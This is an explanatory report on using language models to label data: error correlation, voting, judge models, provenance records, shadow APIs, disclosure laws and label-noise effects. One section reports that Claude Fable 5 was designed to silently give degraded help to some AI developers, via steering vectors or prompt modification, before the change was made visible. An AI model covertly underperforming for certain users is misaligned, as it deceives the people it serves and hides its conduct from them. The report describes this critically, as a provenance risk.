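Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

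Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes combining the best ones less useful. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the similarity among accurate models. If the key is wrong on a question, good models will agree on the true answer and be counted as making the same mistake.

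For yes-or-no labels, two models that mislabel the same message always agree, because there is only one wrong answer. The company should therefore count how often two models are wrong on the same message. Two independent models with 80% accuracy would both be wrong on about 12 of 300 reference messages. If they are instead always both right or both wrong on half of the messages and independent on the rest, they would both be wrong on about 36.

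Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. This figure overstates how much their errors would overlap in labelling, because an event nobody could have foreseen makes even unrelated forecasters wrong in the same direction. But Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so surprising events probably don't explain all of the correlation between the models.

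### Why studies of voting disagree

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026). A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help because the models make the same mistakes.

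That conclusion is a little too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was about 10 points more accurate than the average model. The weaker models, some of which scored below 60%, probably also account for some of its shortfall. With four options per question, 15 random guessers would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time. So although the researchers stress that on 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right, this doesn't show that the group had the answers and only needed a way to pick them out.

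Liu and Hou's study of twelve small open models, from the 2026 conference of the European computational-linguistics association, looks more favourable. Besides the dataset that used GPT-4's labels as the answers, they tested a second one on which GPT-4 scored 83.6% and the best small model 81.6%. A plain vote scored 78.1% and Dawid–Skene 78.3%, but three other methods that weight annotators by estimated reliability reached 84.0%. One of them, Wawa, gives more weight to annotators that agree more often with the majority. These combinations appear to include labels from crowd workers, so they don't show that small models alone can match GPT-4.

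Lu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator*, describe AutoAnnotator, which combines a vote with a cascade. Three small classifiers, already trained to detect sentiment or toxic language, vote on each text. If they disagree too much, an API model supplies the label, and after every 2,000 such texts the classifiers train on its answers. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the API model, AutoAnnotator cost 74% less than having GPT-3.5-turbo label everything. Accuracy on the toxicity tasks rose from 71.4% to 77.6%.

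On sentiment, AutoAnnotator with GPT-3.5-turbo scored 73.1%, but the best of the three original classifiers had already scored 72.7% with no API calls. Lu and colleagues chose the batch size of 2,000 after trying four sizes on one of their six test datasets. The results there ranged from 73.1% to 78.6% without a clear pattern, so some of the reported gain may be luck. The system did much better when people labelled the disputed texts, reaching 81.8% on sentiment and 88.3% on toxicity.

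A vote among large commercial models can be wrong too. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether passages in company accounts met particular accounting rules. The three models disagreed on 44% of 20,000 items, and people labelled nearly all the disputed ones. On those items, GPT-4.1 answered "not complied" 95.5% of the time and was right on only 18%. Dawid–Skene did no better than a plain vote, because three models provided too little information to estimate a full table of error rates for each.

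The table below lists these results. The accounting scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the labels and counts common labels more heavily. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Models voting | Weakest model | Best model | Plain vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colombian law | 15 | 0.577 | 0.905 | 0.843 |
| Research-paper segments | 12 small, plus crowd workers | 0.543 | 0.816 | 0.781 |
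| Sentiment | 7 open-weight | 0.292 | 0.693 | 0.561 |
| Toxicity | 7 open-weight | 0.500 | 0.738 | 0.730 |
| Sentiment | 4 API | 0.691 | 0.711 | 0.721 |
| Toxicity | 4 API | 0.714 | 0.756 | 0.745 |
| Disputed accounting items | 3 API | 0.095 | 0.713 | 0.671 |

The plain vote beat the best model only once, by one point, in the group whose members were closest in accuracy. The studies that seem to favour combining models don't contradict this, because Liu and Hou's gains came from weighting the annotators, and AutoAnnotator's came from specialised classifiers and from sending disagreements to another model. A vote usually beats a typical member of the group, which is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, but the company can tell which is best from its reference set.

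Projects can also use human labels to train a classifier that combines the models' answers. Akasukpe and colleagues trained one on the three models' probabilities and a numerical summary of each text, and it scored 0.817 on the disputed items, compared with 0.713 for the best model. Without the text summary, it scored only about 0.727, so most of the gain came from learning which kinds of text each model gets wrong. Training the classifier took thousands of human labels, which few small projects have. Nobody checked the 11,161 items on which the models agreed, and models that share errors can all give the same wrong label. A project that uses agreement to decide what people review should therefore also have them check a sample of the unanimous labels.

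If the company does want a vote, it should consider more than each model's accuracy. Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is the right choice only when the models' errors are independent. For other cases, they suggest adding one model at a time, each time choosing the one whose answers add the most information about the correct label to what the chosen models already provide. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, this method beat picking the most accurate models for the same number of queries. A slightly weaker model from another family may therefore be a better third voter than a stronger one from the same family as the first two.

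### Splitting the work by role

Suppose the company also wants a student model that explains how to reset a router. An open-weight model writes four replies to each customer question. A filter removes replies that are in the wrong language or mention a button the router doesn't have. A judge model then selects the best remaining reply, or ranks the remaining replies for preference training.

Having an open-weight model write the data and a hosted model judge it suits the way providers charge. Writing uses many output tokens, which are expensive on a hosted model, while a judge reads a lot and may output only a number. If the judge is also open-weight, the providers' restrictions on training a chatbot don't apply.

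The judge has to detect the writer's mistakes. If 70% of the replies are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, about 9% of the accepted replies are bad. If the judge makes many of the same mistakes as the writer and so accepts 60% of the bad replies, that share rises to about 22%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. Judges may also rate answers from related models more highly. Where possible, a project should use a check that doesn't depend on a language model, as the Olmo team did when it ran the Python solutions against test cases.

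### Three mixed pipelines

*UltraFeedback* (2023) describes an early preference dataset that divided the work by role. Commercial and open models wrote four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them. GPT-4 received all four answers together when rating specific qualities, such as truthfulness, but received them one at a time when giving overall scores. The researchers used the scores to train reward models, which learn to predict how good an answer is. Adding other public datasets improved the reward models' accuracy by 3.1% when they were trained on the overall scores and by 4.2% when they were trained on the detailed ratings. The researchers suggest that seeing the answers together helped GPT-4 apply a consistent standard.

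The data-tools company Argilla later found that some answers had top overall scores even though GPT-4's written comments on them were very critical. This looks more like a mistake in processing the scores than poor judgement by GPT-4. Argilla could find the problem because the dataset included the comments and detailed ratings as well as the overall scores. In its own version of the dataset, it used the average of the detailed ratings instead of the overall score.

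Later open recipes mix many more sources. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reused the data from the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and reports totals of 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs. The fine-tuning examples include 302,406 based on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, as well as 227,579 examples of tool use and 186,345 Python problems. Only 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote by hand.

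*Olmo 3* calls pairing good answers with deliberately weak ones *delta learning*. Imitating the good answers no longer helped the student model, but they became useful again when the Olmo team paired them with worse ones.

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that using one strong model and one weak one isn't enough. A mixed preference set made for the earlier Olmo 2 raised the average benchmark score of a small Qwen model by 3.2 points. Data from five single pairs of models raised it by only 0.6 points on average, and by 1.3 with the best pair. A larger gap in size didn't reliably help either. When the student was a small Gemma model, pairing a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 0.6-billion one raised the score by 1.6 points, while pairing a 32-billion one with the same weak model raised it by 0.3. The mixed set may have had advantages besides variety,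 but the result fits the Olmo team's finding that judged and unjudged pairs worked best together.

The pipeline in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, September 2026) combines model and human labels to train a small model that marks names, addresses and other personal details in 35 languages. The company could use this kind of tool to redact its messages. OpenAI's Luna models supplied most of the new labels. At GPT-6 Luna prices, the latest addition of about 50,000 texts would cost roughly $53, including retries and rejected outputs.

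Graehl spent more per label on the development set. Three OpenAI models of different sizes took part in two rounds of labelling, and software kept the labels on which the rounds agreed exactly. The largest model decided the rest, and the labels were then revised by hand. This is a sensible way to divide a budget, because an error in a test set can distort every later decision, while one wrong training label among thousands does little harm.

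The rest of the training data came from existing human-labelled collections, each of which marks only some kinds of detail. If a collection never marks dates, a model shouldn't learn from it to leave dates unmarked. Graehl therefore counted unmarked words as negatives only for the kinds of detail each collection covers. In one experiment, adding the human labels raised F1 on human-labelled text by ten points without lowering it on model-labelled text. The later revised version scored 88.2 on human-labelled text in seven languages, compared with 69.1 for GLiNER2, a published open model.

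Graehl also tested three local language models as annotators on 659 passages. Between 5% and 8% of their outputs were invalid, and in those cases the small trained tagger supplied the labels instead. This raised the score of Gemma 4 31B from 84.0 to 90.1, but the tagger alone scored 91.5 and was hundreds of times faster. The comparison favours the tagger, because OpenAI models had produced both its training labels and most of the reference labels. Even so, using a second model only when an output is invalid does not correct wrong labels that are in the right format.

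The local labels were still useful once Graehl allowed for the text they missed. Gemma 4 31B marked about 80% as much text as Luna. When Graehl trained on 1,652 of Gemma's examples and ignored the unmarked words instead of treating them as negatives, recall rose by 2.8 points and precision fell by 0.3 points.

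## Establishing and recording which model made each label

When several models share the work, the company needs to know which one produced each label. That way, if it later finds that one model missed most of the hazards reported in German, it can relabel that model's share of the 100,000 messages and keep the rest. The record needs more than a name such as "GPT-6 Luna", because one name can cover several different models, and even a single model can answer the same question differently on different days.

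### Why one name can produce different labels

Many providers offer a model under both a general name and a dated one. "gpt-5-2025-08-07" identifies a single release, while "gpt-5" is an *alias*, a name that the provider can point at a newer release. If the provider does this, the labels may change without any error message. Using the dated name avoids the problem. Many APIs also return the name of the release that produced each response, and the project should save it.

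A dated model name works only until the provider retires the model, and access can also end without the usual notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Access stopped on June 12 because of a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the model's documentation. Anthropic was adjusting the model's safeguards again by August, so the interruption was temporary.

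Open-weight models don't disappear in this way, but they circulate in many versions. People often *quantise* a model, storing each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. A 31-billion-parameter model takes up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Hilbig ran a model of that size on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory, so it must have been a compressed copy. At 4 bits, each weight can take only one of 16 values within its group, and the rounding slightly changes the model's probabilities. If the full model labels a message "hazard" with 51% probability, the compressed copy may label it "no hazard".

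Even the same weights on the same machine can give different answers to the same request. Some of this variation is deliberate, and a setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, but on a busy server rounding sometimes still changes the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the GPU adds up the numbers for each request. The answer can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service.

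Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave an open-weight Qwen model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After they changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 responses were the same.

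A yes-or-no label is a single token, so rounding can change it only when "yes" and "no" are almost equally probable. Labels that follow several hundred tokens of reasoning are less stable, because one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion. A company that runs its own open-weight model can prevent this variation with software like He's, which is somewhat slower. Customers of a hosted model usually have to accept the variation and measure it.

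### The shadow API audit

A company can also pay for one model and receive another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated *shadow APIs*, its term for unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without disclosing where they send customers' requests. Some sell access in countries where the model's developer doesn't. The definition excludes documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure.

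The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Among these, 92 projects used language models over an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched for the same web addresses elsewhere and identified 17 services in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

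Between September and December 2025 they tested three of the services in depth, examining eight models on each, for a total of 24 *endpoints*, or points of access to a particular model. Their main test was a *fingerprint* made with a program called LLMmap, which sends a set of chosen questions, converts the answers into numbers and measures how far those numbers are from those of known models. The program gives the closest known model as its guess.

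At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the model advertised. Three more endpoints (12.5%) matched the advertised model but were much further from it than the official API was. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. At two services, the model sold as DeepSeek's reasoning model matched DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

Four of the 11 mismatches behind the 45.83% figure pointed to a larger or newer model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, rather than a cheaper one. Labels from those endpoints might be better than the customer expected, but the record would still list the wrong model.

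Zhang and colleagues also caution that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is behind an endpoint. In their tests, the fingerprints of two services' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Yet the same endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B, which is about as large as GLM-4-9B, scored 3% on those problems, so GLM-4-9B is very unlikely to have come close to GPT-5. The services may have switched models between the two tests, or the real model may have been missing from LLMmap's list, so that it picked the closest model on the list. LLMmap is probably better at detecting that an endpoint differs from the official model than at identifying the substitute.

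To measure the error rates, the researchers set up six endpoints, three serving the model they claimed to serve and three serving a different one. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of tests on the first three and missed the substitution in 5% of tests on the others. The share of flagged endpoints that are actually fake depends on how common substitution is. It is about 78% if one endpoint in ten is fake, but about 24% if one in a hundred is.

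They also used Model Equality Testing, which collects many answers from an endpoint and from the official API and checks whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. It raised false alarms 4.67% of the time and missed 18.67% of substitutions. The test is also useful for reputable hosts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who invented it, applied it in 2024 to commercial services that hosted Meta's Llama models, and at 11 of 31 endpoints the answers differed from those from Meta's published weights. A project that rents an open-weight model from a host should therefore record both the host and the model.

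Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check by matching its own fingerprint at all three shadow services. But its accuracy there on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams, was about 37%, compared with 83.82% on the official API. On a test of legal reasoning, its accuracy was 40 to 43 points lower than on the official API. The other two models tested on these questions scored much closer to their official versions.

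Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the real model but switched off its reasoning to save money. That alone doesn't seem to explain the results, because GPT-4 did well on such questions in 2023 without a separate reasoning stage. A limit on output length that cut off some answers would also fit the results. The three services agreed with the official API on nearly the same share of questions, between 49.57% and 49.65%, so they may have shared a supplier or a faulty setting. Whatever the cause, a company that checked only the model's identity would have accepted these labels. It would have noticed the problem at once if it had run its reference set through the same endpoint.

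The audit found no link between an endpoint's price and its quality, although 24 endpoints are too few to rule one out. The researchers recommend official access wherever possible. Otherwise, they advise testing the endpoint with at least 24 fingerprint questions before use and repeating a few of them daily or every few thousand requests.

Resold access can also fail suddenly. In February, Anthropic described a proxy network that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests. When Anthropic bans such accounts, a legitimate labelling job running through them stops too.

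### When the provider alters its own model's answers

Buying directly from the developer doesn't remove every doubt. In June 2026 the press reported that Anthropic had designed Claude Fable 5 to give some AI developers worse help without telling them. The original system card, the company's document describing the model's tests and safeguards, confirms the substance of these reports.

The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the passage before Anthropic removed it. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and listed three possible methods:

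- Prompt modification changes the instructions before the model reads them.
- Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations that push it towards or away from a kind of behaviour.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights that can adjust the model's behaviour.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

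According to the system card passage that Willison quoted, the safeguard would not make Fable 5 fall back to another model, so the customer would get an answer from a weakened Fable 5. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) supports this reading, as it describes the first safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the safeguard, not quite accurately, as a silent switch to a less capable model.

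The day after the release, following criticism from researchers, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. According to the revised card, dated June 11, the API now blocks a flagged request and returns a reason. In the apps, Claude Opus answers instead and the user gets a notice. API customers can also choose to have a fallback model answer automatically, and the response then shows that the fallback was used.

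The silent version would hardly have affected the support-message job, because it targeted requests about building AI and the messages are about chargers and refunds. Even if it had affected 0.03% of requests at random, only about 30 of the 100,000 messages would have been involved. A project that used Fable 5 to write or grade code for training large models was far more likely to get altered answers. Every altered answer would have carried the correct model name, date and settings, so no log could have revealed the problem. The project could have found it only by testing the model on similar tasks with known answers.

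The visible version creates the simpler problem that one job can now contain answers from two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. A project should therefore save the model name from every response, not just once per job.

Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August. A project that labelled biology papers in both July and late August would probably have lost many more to refusals in July. Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Recording the annotator as "Claude Fable, summer 2026" would therefore not identify the model version or the safeguards in place.

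### The record to keep for each label

A good provenance record lets someone else find the source text, repeat the request and see what happened to the answer. Here is one for a message in the support job, with invented identifiers.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Source item | Message 48213, redacted version 2, text hash 7c1e… |
| Model requested | gpt-6-luna |
| Model named in the response | gpt-6-luna-2026-10-06 |
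| Base model | Not disclosed by the provider |
| Provider and route | OpenAI, direct account, batch service |
| Date and time | December 1, 2026, 14:07 UTC |
| Prompt | Hazard prompt, version 7, hash e05b… |
| Settings | Low reasoning, up to 500 output tokens, one message per request |
| Raw output | "no" |
| Later edits | Changed to "yes" by reviewer 2 on December 3: "casing went soft while charging" counts as a hazard under guideline 4 |
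| Final label | Yes |
| Terms in force | OpenAI Services Agreement, effective January 1, 2026, saved copy |

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from a text or file. Changing even one character produces a different code, so a matching hash shows that the text is the same one the model read. Without the hash, the company might later redact more details from message 48213 and then wonder why the model no longer gives the same answer.

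For an open-weight model, the record should include a hash of the weight files, which distinguishes a compressed copy from the original even if both have the same file name. It should also include the name and version of the serving software and the template that formats the prompt for the model. If the annotator was fine-tuned, the record should also name its base model, because some traits can pass from the annotator to a student only when both models come from the same base.

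The raw output needs its own field because mistakes made after the model answered may not be visible in the final label. Suppose the model wrote "no hazard", but a script stored "yes" because the answer contained the word "hazard". If the company saved the raw output, it can correct thousands of such labels in a few seconds instead of paying for the whole job again.

If a cascade used two models on one message, each answer should have its own record, and the final label should point to the answer it came from. The same applies when models vote, because a record with only the winning label can't show, for example, that one model was wrong about every message in German.

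The company should keep a dated copy of each set of terms in the record and note which labels those terms cover. Providers revise their terms, so a web link will eventually lead to a different text.

The records take up little space. At about 1 kilobyte each, 100,000 records take up 100 megabytes, or less if the company stores the prompt, settings and terms once and refers to them by number. Starting on time is harder, and nobody can reliably reconstruct a model version or a raw output six months later. The records may also contain personal details that the model repeated in its answer, so the company should protect them as carefully as the messages. If a customer asks the company to delete their data, it can use the message numbers to find every label and output that came from that customer.

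### Relabelling a fixed sample each week

A record shows what the provider called the model, but not whether the model still behaves as it did last month. If the company keeps labelling new messages, it can check this by having the model label the same sample every week.

1. Choose 300 messages with human labels, half of them hazards, and keep them out of the training set.
2. Label them several times on the first day with the final prompt and settings. The differences between these runs show how much the labels vary when nothing has changed.
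3. Save the most common answer for each message as the baseline.
4. Relabel the sample every week in exactly the same way as the real messages, and count the labels that differ from the baseline. A refusal counts as a difference.
5. If the count is unusually high, stop the job and run the sample again.

If about three of the 300 labels differ in an ordinary week, nine or more will differ in only about 0.4% of weeks when nothing has changed. An alarm set at nine would therefore go off by mistake about once in five years. At November prices, each check costs about 2 cents with GPT-6 Luna or $1.68 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

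As in the reference set, the extra hazards make a change in recall easier to see. If recall falls from 70% to 60%, about 15 of the 150 hazard labels will change. In a random sample of 300 messages, only about three labels would change, too few to distinguish from normal weekly variation.

When the alarm goes off, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. If twelve labels all moved from "hazard" to "no hazard", the model has probably become less cautious. If six moved each way, accuracy may be the same. Comparing the changed labels with the human labels shows whether accuracy rose or fell. The company should avoid mixing old and new labels without recording which are which, since a classifier could otherwise treat a change of annotator as a change in customers' complaints.

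A local model with fixed weights is a useful control for a hosted model. If the company reruns both on the same sample and both models' labels change, the cause is probably a change in the company's own software, such as an edited prompt. If only the hosted model's labels change, the cause is probably on the provider's side. The company can then use its records to find the labels made since the last good check and redo them.

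This check detects changes only on the kinds of messages in the sample, so a new safeguard that blocks messages about lithium batteries would go unnoticed if none of the 300 mentions them. A job that finishes in a day doesn't need weekly checks, but running the sample at the start and the end costs almost nothing. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the company should label the sample with both that model and its planned replacement before the old one is retired.

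### What developers have to disclose

The European Union and California both require some developers to publish information about their training data. Neither law requires a record as detailed as the one above, but a developer without one could struggle to give even general information accurately.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027. The Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2, 2026.

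In the template's section on synthetic data, a provider has to state whether it used AI-generated data that it created itself or had someone create for it, and whether this was text, images or something else. It also has to name the general-purpose models that generated the data, if they are on the market, and give some information about any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. It doesn't have to list prompts, settings or individual labels. A ready-made synthetic dataset that the provider downloaded, such as EngGPT2's NVIDIA dataset, seems to belong in the section on public datasets instead, so a reader who looks only at the synthetic section could miss it.

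California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to the public in California. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets used to train these systems, including the datasets' sources, whether they contain personal information and what types of labels they use. xAI sued to overturn the law just before it took effect, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

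AB 2013 requires much less disclosure about synthetic data than the EU template. The developer has to state whether it used "synthetic data generation" and may explain why, but doesn't have to name the model. The law defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Invented customer messages clearly fit this definition, but a yes-or-no label that a model attaches to a real message arguably doesn't, because the message itself isn't artificial. On that reading, a developer could describe the type of label without revealing that a model produced it. The wording allows this reading, though it is a poor one for a law about transparency.

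The hazard classifier probably falls outside both laws because it isn't a general-purpose model and it sorts messages instead of generating content. AB 2013 probably does apply to the student model that explains how to reset a router if customers in California can use it, even if the company only fine-tuned someone else's model. The EU duty probably doesn't apply to the student model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

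Both laws apply to model developers, not to those who only sell datasets. A company that buys labels should therefore write the provenance fields it needs into the purchase contract.

### Testing where a dataset came from

There are a few ways to investigate the source of a dataset that has no records, but they work far better on long answers than on short labels.

One possibility is a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to its model's text. In the method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step. The model then slightly favours the green ones. Someone who has the key counts the green tokens in a text and calculates

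z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. If half of the vocabulary is green and a 200-token answer contains 130 green tokens, z is 30 / √50 = 4.2. Ordinary text would score that high about once in 90,000 cases.

A watermark can leave traces in a student model. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, fine-tuned models on watermarked answers and tested whether the students' own output favored green tokens. They detected this preference with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

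A detected watermark is strong evidence, but the test often isn't available. The provider must have watermarked the text, and usually only the provider has the key, so a buyer can't run the test alone. Rewriting the answers with another model also weakens the pattern. Failing to find a watermark therefore proves very little. The method is useless for yes-or-no labels because a single token is too short to hold a pattern. A provider could hide a pattern across thousands of labels only by changing some of them.

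A model's style can also reveal which model wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and much of the signal remained after another model had rewritten or translated the texts. However, the classifier could choose only among those five, so it would have attributed a sixth model's text to one of them, much as LLMmap may have done with GPT-5. Text that resembles Claude's may also come from an open-weight model that picked up Claude's style by training on its answers. An answer that contains "I am ChatGPT" is even weaker evidence, since people have posted many such answers on the web and any model may have learned to repeat them.

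The best test for class labels is to repeat the labelling. Suppose a seller states that GPT-6 Luna produced all the labels, and supplies the prompt and settings. The buyer uses them to relabel 300 messages with the same release. If that model's labels normally differ between runs on 1% of messages, about three labels should differ. A different model of similar accuracy might give different labels for 10%, or about 30. The two cases are easy to tell apart, and the test costs a few cents.

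Close agreement is good evidence for the seller's claim, though a closely related model could produce it too. Poor agreement is harder to interpret, because a changed prompt or later human corrections would also cause it. If the provider has retired the model, the buyer can't run the test.

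## What label errors do to the trained model

Good records let the company find and redo many bad labels, but some will remain in the training set. Their effect on the classifier depends more on how they are distributed than on how many there are. A classifier can learn well despite many random errors, but if a smaller number are concentrated in one kind of message, it will learn to repeat the mistake.

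### Errors scattered at random

Suppose the annotator model flips the correct label with the same probability *e*, whatever the message contains. If *p* is the true chance that a message with certain wording reports a hazard, the training set will show "yes" for that wording with probability

p̃ = (1 − 2e)p + e.

When p is 0.5, p̃ is also 0.5, and as long as e is below 0.5, p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p is. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels, provided it has enough examples to learn p̃ accurately.

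This holds even when half of the "yes" labels are wrong. If 10,000 of the 100,000 messages report hazards and e is 10%, the annotator labels 9,000 hazard reports "yes", along with 9,000 harmless messages. The wrong labels are spread over messages about refunds, passwords and late parcels, while the correct ones fall on messages that share words such as "melted" and "smoke". A clear hazard report still gets a "yes" 90% of the time, and a refund request only 10%.

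Random errors do increase the number of examples the classifier needs, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 2.8 times at 20%. Random errors also move the classifier's probabilities towards one half. At a 10% error rate, if the company wants to flag every message with at least a 20% chance of being a hazard, it has to set the cut-off at 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 26%.

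Annotators usually miss hazards at a different rate than they raise false alarms. The model in the earlier reference test missed 30% of hazards and raised false alarms on 13% of other messages. If those errors were random within each group, p̃ would be about 0.13 + 0.57p, and the classifier would flag only messages with a true hazard probability above 65%. Lowering its cut-off from 50% to about 42% would make it flag messages with a true probability above 50%.

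### Errors that depend on the text

Now suppose the annotator reads formal English well but often misses informal hazard reports such as "charger went all gooey lol". Of the 10,000 hazard reports, 2,000 are in informal English. The annotator finds 95% of the formal reports and 30% of the informal ones, so its overall recall is still 82%. (These figures are also invented.)

For simplicity, we assume that all of these reports are unmistakable to a person and that the annotator raises no false alarms. In the training set, a formal report has a 95% chance of being labeled "yes" and an informal one has a 30% chance. A classifier that can tell the two styles apart learns both probabilities, so with a cut-off of 50% it flags every formal report and no informal ones.

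The student is better than its annotator on formal messages but worse on informal ones, where the annotator's recall was 30% and the student's is zero. The student's overall recall of 80% barely reflects this change. Training on more labels from the same annotator would only increase the student's confidence in classifying informal reports as harmless. If the annotator had found 60% of the informal reports, the student would have flagged them all.

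The mechanism is the same in real classifiers, although they don't divide messages this neatly. Testing the student on more of the annotator's labels won't reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistake. Human labels will reveal it if they cover enough informal hazard reports. A random reference set of 300 messages would include only about six, so the company would need to look for more.

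### Small classifiers trained on one model's labels

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on model-made labels. They trained RoBERTa-base, a small relative of Google's BERT that can classify text but isn't built to write it, on up to 5,000 texts per task. The four tasks were to judge whether film reviews were positive, sort products into four categories, decide whether sentences in party manifestos were about the past, present or future, and label tweets as hate speech, merely offensive, or neither.

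The model-made labels came from two open-weight Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt included three worked examples. Lu and Smith trained each classifier five times and also measured how many test texts got the same prediction in every run.

| Task | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, 3B labels | Accuracy, 7B labels | Same prediction in all runs, human labels | Same, 3B labels | Same, 7B labels |
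| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Products | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 89% | 47% | 77% |

The source of the labels hardly mattered for film reviews. For manifestos and tweets, accuracy understates the damage because some classes are rare. Macro F1 fell from 79 to 61 on manifestos and from 75 to 57 on tweets with the 7-billion-parameter model's labels. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the annotator and the student did worst on the rare classes, which would be expected if the student had learned the annotator's mistakes.

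The drop in consistency matters to anyone who retrains a classifier regularly, since many messages could change category even though nothing about them has changed. One likely cause is that inconsistent labels push the student's probabilities towards the cut-off, where small differences between runs can tip a decision. (One pair of results looks wrong. The manifesto classifiers trained on the 3-billion-parameter model's labels supposedly had identical accuracy in all five runs, although half of their predictions changed.)

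Accuracy also stopped improving sooner with model-made labels. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the student's expected error into two parts:

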